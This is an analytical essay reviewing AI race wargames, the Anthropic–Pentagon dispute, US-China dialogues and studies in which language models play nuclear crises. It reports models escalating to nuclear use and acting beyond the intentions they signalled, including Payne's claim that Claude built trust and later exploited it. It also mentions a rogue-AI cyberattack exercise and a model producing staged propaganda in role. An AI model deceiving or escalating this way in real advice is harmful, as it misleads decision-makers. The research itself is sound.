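Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It grew out of a free-form role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, mostly with 8 to 12 players.

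Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team takes up to two actions of its own invention and decides which AI research to pursue. The teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep a choice secret from everyone but the facilitator. The facilitator works out the results from each team's budget, its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and dice rolls.

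The company teams spent a lot of time telling both governments how much AI safety mattered, but in private they often neglected it until the last moment. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to release the most powerful AI a chance to delay over safety concerns, and no team accepted. The theory of costly signals predicts that a company's safety talk will be a poor guide to its behaviour, because the company gives up nothing by talking and nobody else can see its secret research.

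Deals to slow the race were rare, and usually at least one party secretly broke them. Adding companies to a deal makes a breach more likely, even if they are as honest as governments. If each party independently had an 80% chance of keeping its word, a deal between two governments would hold 64% of the time, and one that also depended on two companies would hold 41%. The game's ending probably encourages cheating too, because players who know it is the last turn don't have to live with a ruined reputation or with the AI they have just released.

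Autonomous weapons were a common source of tension. The American government team would ask a company to build them, and the company's players would argue over whether to agree. Some refused, but in quite a few games they agreed in exchange for resources or favourable policy, and they often did the work in secret. A rival could then have believed that a company was restraining its government when it was actually helping.

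American company teams usually sided with the US government but often deceived it. The players running China and its company tended to sit at one table and plan together without being told to. This may reflect the players' assumptions more than how China works. At least 34 of the 43 games took place in Britain, the United States or elsewhere in Europe, and the facilitators noticed that many players were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Chinese military researchers made a similar assumption about Google DeepMind. People in both countries may see foreign companies as arms of the state while assuming their own are independent.

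Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions and wrote up the lessons. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so a phrase like "quite a few games" rests partly on memory. The rules also produced some of the patterns. The designers arranged for companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, and facilitators made it harder for the American team to nationalise a company, so it is unsurprising that governments fell behind or that China controlled its companies more closely. The bargaining over weapons is more interesting because the players had a real choice about it.

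### One refusal, several prices

Anthropic faced a similar choice in February 2026. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

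Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that on August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

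Anthropic may not have been signalling to anybody. It objected to the two uses themselves, and a company can refuse a contract without thinking about how Beijing will see it. But a costly act can reveal something about whoever takes it, even unintentionally, and observers disagree widely about how much this one cost Anthropic.

Anthropic's most obvious loss from refusing was a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the designation also threatened its wider business with firms that work for the military. How much resolve the refusal shows depends on what the company expected on February 26, not on what happened later. If it expected to lose one contract, it showed less resolve than if it expected to be blacklisted. Its decision not to give way after the blacklisting is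 better evidence of resolve, because by then it knew much more about what it stood to lose.

The Pentagon said lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court found this fear reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin had rejected a different fear, that Anthropic would sabotage its own software. She pointed out that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its technology. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran in March.

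Other Americans disagreed about whether the limits harmed the country. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials backed a rehearing. Foretek reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026) that the supporters' filings claimed Anthropic's position strengthens the government's global edge in AI. A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon and cited the company's own warnings about advanced AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). A company that warns of danger to seem responsible can thus give its opponents a reason to distrust it.

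We can only guess how a Chinese military planner would interpret the refusal. The planner might conclude that the Pentagon wants weapons that fire without human approval, although a demand for all lawful uses doesn't prove that. Another might dismiss the refusal because some other company will accept the Pentagon's terms, or might expect American forces to be weaker while they replace Claude. A very suspicious planner could think the company and the government had staged the quarrel, although a blacklisting and two lawsuits would be extreme steps to take for show.

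Any of these planners would probably reason more like the appeals judges than like Lin, who looked closely at the government's motives. The appeals judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said that the definition of a supply chain risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Military planners also have to prepare for what a rival could do, whatever its reasons. To them, a company's principles matter only if they limit the weapons its government can get.

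### A government against the company it backed

Officials in three European exercises had the opposite problem, because they had to control a company their own government had promoted. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members over two turns.

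In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. The Cabinet could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but it had no similar way to control a model that people had already downloaded.

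The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an unusually bad run of ordinary crime, when they could have been responding. They wanted governments to agree in advance on what would turn an AI incident into a national crisis. Agreeing in advance may not prevent such debates, since players in the Berlin games who had agreed on their responses beforehand still argued about which stage of the crisis they had reached. Officials would have less to argue about if the threshold were something they could count, such as the number of hospitals offline, rather than how serious the attacks seem.

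Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting a failure of oversight and accepting the political and economic damage of turning on a strategic asset. That damage could make the decision a strong signal to other countries. Suppose that criminals had used FlowGPT to attack hospitals abroad, and the victims' government suspected the state that had funded the model of tolerating the attacks. Shutting down the model would convince that government more than condemning the criminals would, provided that it knew how much the state was giving up. The exercises couldn't test this, because everyone played for the same Cabinet.

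Nobody played the developer either, although its cooperation was one of the main problems. The Cabinet had no reliable way to evaluate the model and had to trust a risk assessment from a company with an interest in the result. The officials concluded that governments need their own technical experts and should use public funding and procurement to obtain more information. This is sensible, but the scenario had assumed that independent evidence was lacking, and the UK AI Security Institute does evaluate AI. A real developer taking part might have offered the information in return for something, or explained why it was reluctant to share it.

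### Four imagined futures for nuclear command

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held a workshop about AI in nuclear command systems (NC3) in Washington on April 10, 2025. More than 60 people attended, some of them from civil society. The participants included senior military officers and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir, according to the institute's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025).

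The organisers wrote four imagined worlds, set around 2030, by combining different levels of AI in NC3 with different international rules. Their materials, published as *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025), describe them in detail:

| World | AI in nuclear command | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Widespread, but AI may not recommend changes to nuclear target lists | A joint declaration that most nuclear-armed states have signed, with ways to check compliance |
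| AI Arms Race | Widespread, including AI that updates target lists in real time | None |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Limited to support work such as logistics and maintenance | Public commitments that are hard to verify |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the United States and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Nothing enforceable |

Groups first had to name eight to ten decisions or events that could lead from the present to their world. They then discussed how AI would affect strategic warning (detecting an attack), adaptive targeting (updating targets as circumstances change) and decision support (helping leaders weigh their options) in that world. The organisers asked them not to "fight the scenario". This was a scenario workshop rather than a wargame because it had no opposing teams or moves.

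The third scenario world is the most useful for thinking about signals. In it, states promise to keep people in charge of every critical function, but each defines "critical function" differently, and some may be quietly developing the systems they have renounced. A rival could not tell from the promise alone whether a government meant it or was keeping its options open. The organisers wrote these doubts into the scenario, so they are not findings, but a later game could test them by giving each team its own definition of "critical function".

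The published results are modest. The Institute released its scenarios and questions for others to use. Its chief executive, Philip Reiner, concluded from the workshop and the Institute's related work that AI is likely to spread gradually into many parts of NC3, but that the people who operate these systems distrust the quality of the data and are reluctant to adopt powerful new tools. He also said that governments still lack ways to establish credibility and to signal to one another. Longview Philanthropy, which had funded the workshop, then paid for further work, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*.

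Reiner's point about the operators could matter in a crisis. A rival that reads about the Pentagon's enthusiasm for AI may assume that American nuclear command is already highly automated, while the officers inside it know it isn't. A workshop in Washington can't show whether foreign officials make that mistake, and none of the participants the Institute names came from Russia or China.

### What American and Chinese experts have agreed

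Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security. They had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Diplomats call this a Track II dialogue, meaning the participants are experts who can't commit their governments to anything.

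According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons and that AI-enabled weapons need appropriate human oversight. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle on nuclear weapons in November 2024. The experts may have helped make that possible, but neither government had to give up much to agree unless it had wanted to let AI decide to launch.

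The American and Chinese participants realised early on that they lacked shared definitions, so they built a glossary. Each team wrote its own definitions, and they compared the results without trying to merge them. The first six terms included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". In February 2025 the teams exchanged 20 more terms about AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who took part, told China Daily that the exercise helped the teams see where their perceptions of risk differ.

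If two governments define autonomous weapons differently, the same promise can require different things of them. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, China listed much narrower criteria, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Drone boats that fire automatically but obey an order to return to port are autonomous weapons under the American definition but not under the Chinese criteria. If both governments promised not to use autonomous weapons, the United States would have to give up these boats and China would not. The United States could then believe that China had broken its promise, while China believed that it had kept it.

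The participants have made proposals about signals, but not agreements. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Sisson and other members of the dialogue, divides a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The crisis may begin with a software failure or a deliberate decision, but the other government sees only the action and its effects. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, suggests that the two countries notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled forces and agree on how to communicate when an AI-enabled weapon does something unintended. He also proposes that both countries pledge to have a person authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters at sea and in the air.

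Kahl and his Chinese counterpart Sun Chenghao both recognize that such a pledge would be hard to verify. Kahl notes that it is extremely difficult to tell a drone with AI software from one without it. Sun argues that governments must be able to demonstrate human control, because in many systems the person's approval is only a formality. An American drone-boat commander would need to overcome the same doubt about human approval. We can't infer what the Chinese navy believes from one expert's opinion, but it is better evidence than an American player's guess.

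Sun recommends joint crisis simulations and suggests unintended escalation at land borders or in contested waters as a good subject for joint exercises, but these remain proposals. An earlier project led by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace used scenarios more directly, though on paper. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), produced by Carnegie Endowment and Chinese teams, discusses cyber threats to nuclear command systems and has a section on scenarios of particular concern. The International Crisis Wargame tested the danger of such threats, but without anyone playing Other State. Writing scenarios together lets each side explain which intrusions it would find alarming, but nobody has to decide how to respond to one under time pressure.

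Perkovich and Levite (2021), in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, argue that either country could lower the risk by acting on its own. This avoids the problem of credibility only for measures that are useful even if the rival doesn't believe in them. Requiring senior approval for risky cyber operations could prevent a dangerous intrusion whether or not Beijing hears about the rule, but a promise never to enter Chinese nuclear networks would calm Chinese commanders only if they trusted it.

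Official talks between the US and China have moved slowly. The two governments held their first meeting on AI in May 2024, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. But in September, Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years had passed since the last official meeting. Xiao, who took part in the unofficial talks, worries that governments will increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts.

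### Armed groups and others without a team

The armed group in CNAS's drone game had its own players, but clear examples of this in exercises about AI are hard to find. Organisers usually make such groups part of the scenario instead, like the criminals who used FlowGPT. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack while the participants advise the US president. One of the 18 questions in the NC3 workshop's materials is about how non-state actors could influence each world.

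Early versions of Intelligence Rising included additional teams, but its designers found that players who could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it had few options and little effect on the outcome. This helps explain why civil society rarely gets a team. Think tanks and NGOs arranged seven of the 43 games, but the standard game has no campaigner or aid agency roles for them to play.

This reasoning is weaker now that a group can use powerful AI without building it. In September 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) cited a Financial Times headline saying that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen supported by Iran, had used Anthropic's AI to try to build ballistic missiles. If an AI-guided Houthi weapon sank a ship, the victim's government would have to decide how much to blame the Houthis and how much to blame Iran.

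An armed group could also gain from a misunderstanding between two states. In the drone-boat blockade, it might fake a signal that makes a boat fire on a patrol vessel, then leave the navies to blame each other. A scripted attacker does this only if the organisers have thought of it. People playing the group would look for such opportunities, and they would have no reason to help the two governments understand each other. Organisers could find out whether either government considered a third party before it retaliated.

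### Secrets, posturing and red lines

A government that says exactly what would make it fire also tells its rival how far it can safely go. Companies have a similar problem when they describe a weakness in a product, because competitors, customers and regulators may be in the room. In *Thoughts*, a blog post about an AI security exercise run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, josephtlucas suggests that companies may already have enough channels for sharing information. The problem may be that they think the risks of sharing currently outweigh the benefits.

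Organisers usually use fictional settings so that participants don't have to reveal secrets. The NC3 workshop used hypothetical worlds to avoid classified information, RAND invented FlowGPT, and CSIS invented the countries Green and Purple. An official can explain what Purple would do about a drone attack without revealing an actual war plan, but the organisers can't be sure that the answer applies to the official's own country. Making the invented country more like the real one makes the answer more useful, but it also gives the official more reason to avoid answering.

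Another approach is to work only with public information, so that participants reveal little. Carnegie and its Chinese partners built up a body of unclassified knowledge, and the first American and Chinese glossary entries compared definitions that government agencies had already published. But a government's published definition of human control may differ from the instructions it gives its commanders, and those instructions are what would matter in a crisis.

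Confidentiality makes it easier to speak frankly, because participants have less reason to perform for voters or superiors. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met quietly in neutral countries. Many organisers also use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Participants may still posture, because each team expects the other to report home. If a Chinese expert insists in a private meeting that Beijing would never tolerate armed drones near its coast, the Americans can't easily tell whether the warning is sincere or a bluff that risks nothing. Retired officers can often speak more openly than serving ones, but they may not know the current plans.

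Intelligence Rising deals with deception by making it part of the game. A company team can promise the others that it will stop its research and privately tell the facilitator that it will continue, so the facilitator knows what the team decided. This works well when the players are inventing a strategy for Microsoft or Tencent, but an official protecting a real red line may hide it from the facilitator too.

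Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the results. The Pentagon has released only part of its report on Proud Prophet, more than 40 years after the game, and CSIS sent reporters out before members of Congress began to play. Organisers can protect participants and still publish the scenario and the questions, as the Institute for Security and Technology did, along with the number of people who gave each answer. If there are only two or three Chinese participants, however, even those numbers could reveal who said what.

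## Exercises played by language models

Language models are an attractive substitute for generals and foreign officials, who are hard to recruit. Models have no careers or secrets to protect, and they can play the same crisis hundreds of times while the organisers record every message. But almost all of the best-known games between models reached the nuclear level, whereas American players used nuclear weapons in only two of the 26 Cold War games that Pauly examined. Researchers disagree about whether the models or the games explain this difference.

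### Eight nations run by one model

In an influential early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented nations, each with its own history and goals. In each game, a single model played all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. A language model then wrote the account of the world that the nations received the next day. Each game began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

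All five models in the study escalated, often suddenly, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases, one used a nuclear weapon. Because the same model played all eight nations, a tendency such as answering threats with threats would have affected all of them. The scoring also gave rare events a lot of weight. A nuclear attack scored 60 and a peaceful action scored no lower than −2, so it took at least 30 peaceful actions to offset one attack.

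Newer models have replaced all five, but comparing GPT-4-Base with the other four is still useful. GPT-4-Base is the version of GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it on human feedback, a process in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. It was the most escalatory of the five, and the researchers point out in a policy brief for Stanford HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that it was the only one without this training.

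### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

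Each turn had three phases:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, its own judgement and how far its rival had kept its word.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the rival's next action and said how confident it was.
3. **Decision.** It announced what it intended to do (the signal) and privately chose what it would actually do (the action).

Both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 (450 for a tactical nuclear strike), but the models saw only the descriptions.

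| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Action went further than signal | 18% | 24% | 10% |
| Action fell short of signal | 11% | 26% | 15% |
| Games in which the model reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

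Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76%. The first figure may be slightly too high because it seems to include every action valued at 450 or more, and the options at 850 and 950 describe only threats against cities. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's accident rule replaced a less extreme choice.

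### What the signals could and couldn't do

Sending a signal in this game required no sacrifice, and the rival saw the signal only on the next turn, together with the action. A signal therefore couldn't warn the rival or make it back down that turn, although it could affect the sender's reputation later. The match rates show how honest the models were when signals required no sacrifice, but not how they would respond to a signal that did.

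Payne counted an action as matching the signal if their values were within 50 points of each other. Sending forces across the border (50) after announcing formal protests (3) therefore counted as a match. Most of the nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so almost any difference between the nuclear option signaled and the one chosen counted as a mismatch.

This matters for Payne's claim that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it later. Claude matched its signal for 84% of actions below 200 but exceeded it for 70% of those between 200 and 500. The spacing of the options would produce some of this difference. So would sorting the results by action, because an action high on the ladder is more likely to have exceeded its signal than a low one. Payne also quotes Claude as acknowledging the strategy, but in that passage Claude writes about escalating above what it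 expected its rival to do, not above its own signal.

Accidents also make the figures harder to interpret. At the nuclear level, each action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming a more extreme one, and only the player who chose it knew that this was an accident. In one of its final moves, GPT-5.2 announced and chose 725, but an accident raised the action to 1,000, all-out nuclear war. Payne lists this move as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, and presents it as a surprise strike by a model with a reputation for bluffing. If the overall match rates also count the results of accidents as chosen actions, up to 46 of the roughly 105 actions that went well beyond their signals may not have been deceptive.

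None of the models told its rival that an escalation had been an accident, even though the game prompted them to consider doing so. Some treated seeming reckless as an advantage. Payne gives examples of rivals who took an accident as evidence of aggressive intent. Because no model explained an accident to its rival, the games can't show whether the rival would have believed the explanation. The Stanford misfire game also left this question open.

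### Rules that favoured escalation

Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which include threats and shows of force. Payne puts the figure at 18% for actions valued at 450 or more, but an appendix table gives 14% (four of 28). He concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The published percentages don't establish this, because they don't separate opponents who escalated from those who carried on as before. They also lack a baseline. If opponents de-escalated after 10% of conventional actions, 25% would suggest that nuclear threats worked.

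The rules gave players a good reason not to de-escalate. On each turn, whoever chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models never saw the numbers, but they could learn from earlier turns that escalation gained territory. A threat against cities also gained much less territory until a player had used a nuclear weapon. Payne intended this rule to preserve the distinction between threats and use, but it made nuclear use a way to strengthen later threats. It may have contributed to his finding that models gained credibility through action rather than signals.

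In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a player who conceded would usually lose territory. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. Players were told in one that allies would defect from a leader who backed down, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but a player could keep fighting and win, as in the RAND mathematicians' Cold War Game.

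GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between the two kinds of game. It reached 450 in only one of its six open-ended games but in all eight with deadlines. Payne advises testing models under different kinds of time pressure, because a model that seems restrained may escalate when it is about to lose. This is good advice, but Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, which also differed. Those in the deadline games included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government.

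The evidence is weaker for his claim that high mutual credibility speeds up escalation. The claim rests mainly on one game in which two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also had high mutual credibility but played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. The least credible pair, two copies of Gemini, reached the nuclear level on the first turn.

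Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme and that a defence ministry would presumably use the companies' best models. Payne considers 21 games enough to find major patterns but too few for statistical confidence in every result.

### Small changes to the set-up

Dustin League and William Dawson expected a similar outcome when they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players wrote their moves in their own words and, at first, set their own goals. As League and Dawson report in War on the Rocks, the two states avoided war but held nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red had instructions to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

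They ran each version only a few times. They also acknowledge that their game differed from Payne's in both goals and format, so they don't know which difference mattered. If Red kept its extra weapons in the third version, the instruction may have had this effect only in combination with them.

A year earlier, Elbaum and Panter had produced a large change in the opposite direction in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B, changing either its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, or a few dozen words of its instructions. They ran ten games for each variation.

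| Variation | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Model told to balance its aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | −28% |
| Model told to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The effect of temperature suggests that much of the escalation came from unusual choices, not from the model's most likely answer. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the average by only 8%, so background reading apparently helped much less than a direct request.

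Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if one sentence can make a model more cautious, as in their study, another can make it more aggressive, as League and Dawson found. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so the calmer model may have given better advice or just been more passive. Even with the instruction to de-escalate, the average score on the last day was 6.5, far above the average for the whole game.

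### One question, five answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asks models for advice on a single decision, with no opponent. It contains 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and added sentences that increased the pressure, which turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

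For escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options made up 8% of ERNIE's answers, the lowest share, and 23% of GLM's, the highest. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country doesn't explain the difference. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did.

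GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's, where it reached 450 in 64% of its games. Part of the contrast arises because Payne's figure counts games instead of decisions. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions, it would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games, the average length of GPT-5.2's games in Payne's study. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the set-ups, such as Payne's deadlines, scoring, or opponents that could retaliate.

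The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations, so an official who asked only once could get either.

The choice of country made a large difference too. On average, models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some states, such as Pakistan, do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. There was less effect from sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. They increased the rate significantly for three models, by at most eight percentage points. The researchers didn't have human answers to compare with the models', so they can't say whether officials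 would have been more cautious or more consistent.

### Texts, goals or menus

Panda and Reddie think that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Strategists such as Schelling and Kahn wrote a great deal about threats and resolve, but there is much less work on keeping a conventional war from turning nuclear or on ending a war after limited nuclear use. League and Dawson suggest that the game's goals matter more. The options players are given may also encourage escalation. Ten of Payne's 30 options involved nuclear threats or attacks, which may have made them seem normal, and players couldn't write their own compromise. Payne stresses training on human feedback, which he thinks makes models restrained, though that restraint can fail when they are about to lose.

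Training text alone can't explain why models with the same training behaved differently after one change to their instructions, or why GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, which learned from largely the same text, behaved differently from each other. The list of options alone can't explain the results either. Two of the benchmark's five escalation options were nuclear, so a model choosing at random would have recommended nuclear use 20% of the time. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it for 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the subjects, only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed had a nuclear element, and most resembled an option already on the list.

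Goals and scoring explain the evidence best so far, though League and Dawson's games are too few for a firm conclusion. People may respond to them similarly. In the 1950s, RAND's players dropped hydrogen bombs in the game with fixed rules but none in the free-form one. Training could still determine how strongly a model responds to being told to win.

An experiment could vary the three explanations independently:

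| Factor | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A copy of an open-weight model trained further on works about coercion | A copy trained further on works about settling crises |
| Goal | The player sets its own | The player must resolve the dispute on its own terms |
| Format | Menu | Free-form moves |

This gives eight combinations. If the training text is the main cause, the two copies should behave differently whatever their goal and format. If the goal is the main cause, both copies should use nuclear weapons more when told to win. If the menu is the main cause, nuclear use should be common among players given the menu, even when they set their own goals. The instruction to win might also matter only to the copy trained on coercion, in which case Panda and Reddie would be partly right, and so would League and Dawson. The rules for deciding outcomes would have to be the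 same in all eight combinations, and whoever classified the free-form moves shouldn't know which combination they came from.

By the formula used earlier for the CSIS experiment, distinguishing a 30% rate of nuclear use from a 50% rate takes about 90 games per version. Every game can count towards all three comparisons, so 180 games would be enough for the main effects. Testing whether the factors interact would take several times as many.

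Experiments of this size are feasible. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about Greenland in which models played six geopolitical roles. Its design combined eight models, three languages, four framings and two versions of Russia's role, and produced 3,615 game files. But running more games with one model only measures that model more precisely. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. The experiment would need several models, and some games with people for comparison.

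### Models as advisers

Even a very good version of this experiment would mainly show how models behave. Payne largely accepts this and uses the games to study what he calls machine psychology. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, objects that a model able to mirror human decisions still wouldn't capture how odd people are, alone and in groups. The simulated committees in the Stanford game, which rarely argued, support her point about groups.

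One reply is that models now advise decision-makers. Elbaum and Panter report that American national security agencies have begun to use models, and they imagine a staff officer asking one how to deter Russia after new troop movements. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still shape the options those people see. League and Dawson expect teams of people and AI to make many future decisions, so they want to define wargaming as the study of decision-makers, human or not.

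This is a good reason to study models, but a game between two models still isn't a good guide to what an official would do. An official can ignore a model's advice or keep asking until they get the answer they wanted. If the model's answers are as unstable as those in the benchmark, a few tries might be enough. It would be more informative to give a model's advice to some human players and not to others, as Rautenbach recommends. The European Leadership Network, which published his proposal, wants governments and other funders to support such experiments.

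Panda and Reddie also think AI could help in games that people play. Models could draft scenarios, write injects and turn a player's general intention into a legal move, which would leave people more time to make decisions.

### A model plays Russia

In the National Security Institute's Svalbard game in November 2025, ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The model's prompt set out the priorities of Russian institutions and penalised escalation that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home.

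When Norway tried to inspect the Russian drilling platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested at the UN and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor and began deniable underwater operations. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. NATO had 30 minutes per turn to reach a majority decision, so a clever provocation could leave the alliance without a joint response.

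The model never made a direct nuclear threat. NSI suggests this was because escalation was penalised and because training on a broad range of texts leads models to give measured, consensus-style answers. Panda and Reddie use training text to explain the opposite behaviour. Training text can't explain both restraint and nuclear war unless the explanation specifies which texts matter and when.

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia recognised the model's mix of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations, but several thought it was too logical for the Kremlin and engaged in too little brinkmanship. The model also made factual mistakes. It based an exclusion zone on a maritime safety convention that doesn't provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, and it offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas that Russia doesn't sell there. No human team played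 Russia, so the game can't show whether people would have been more convincing.

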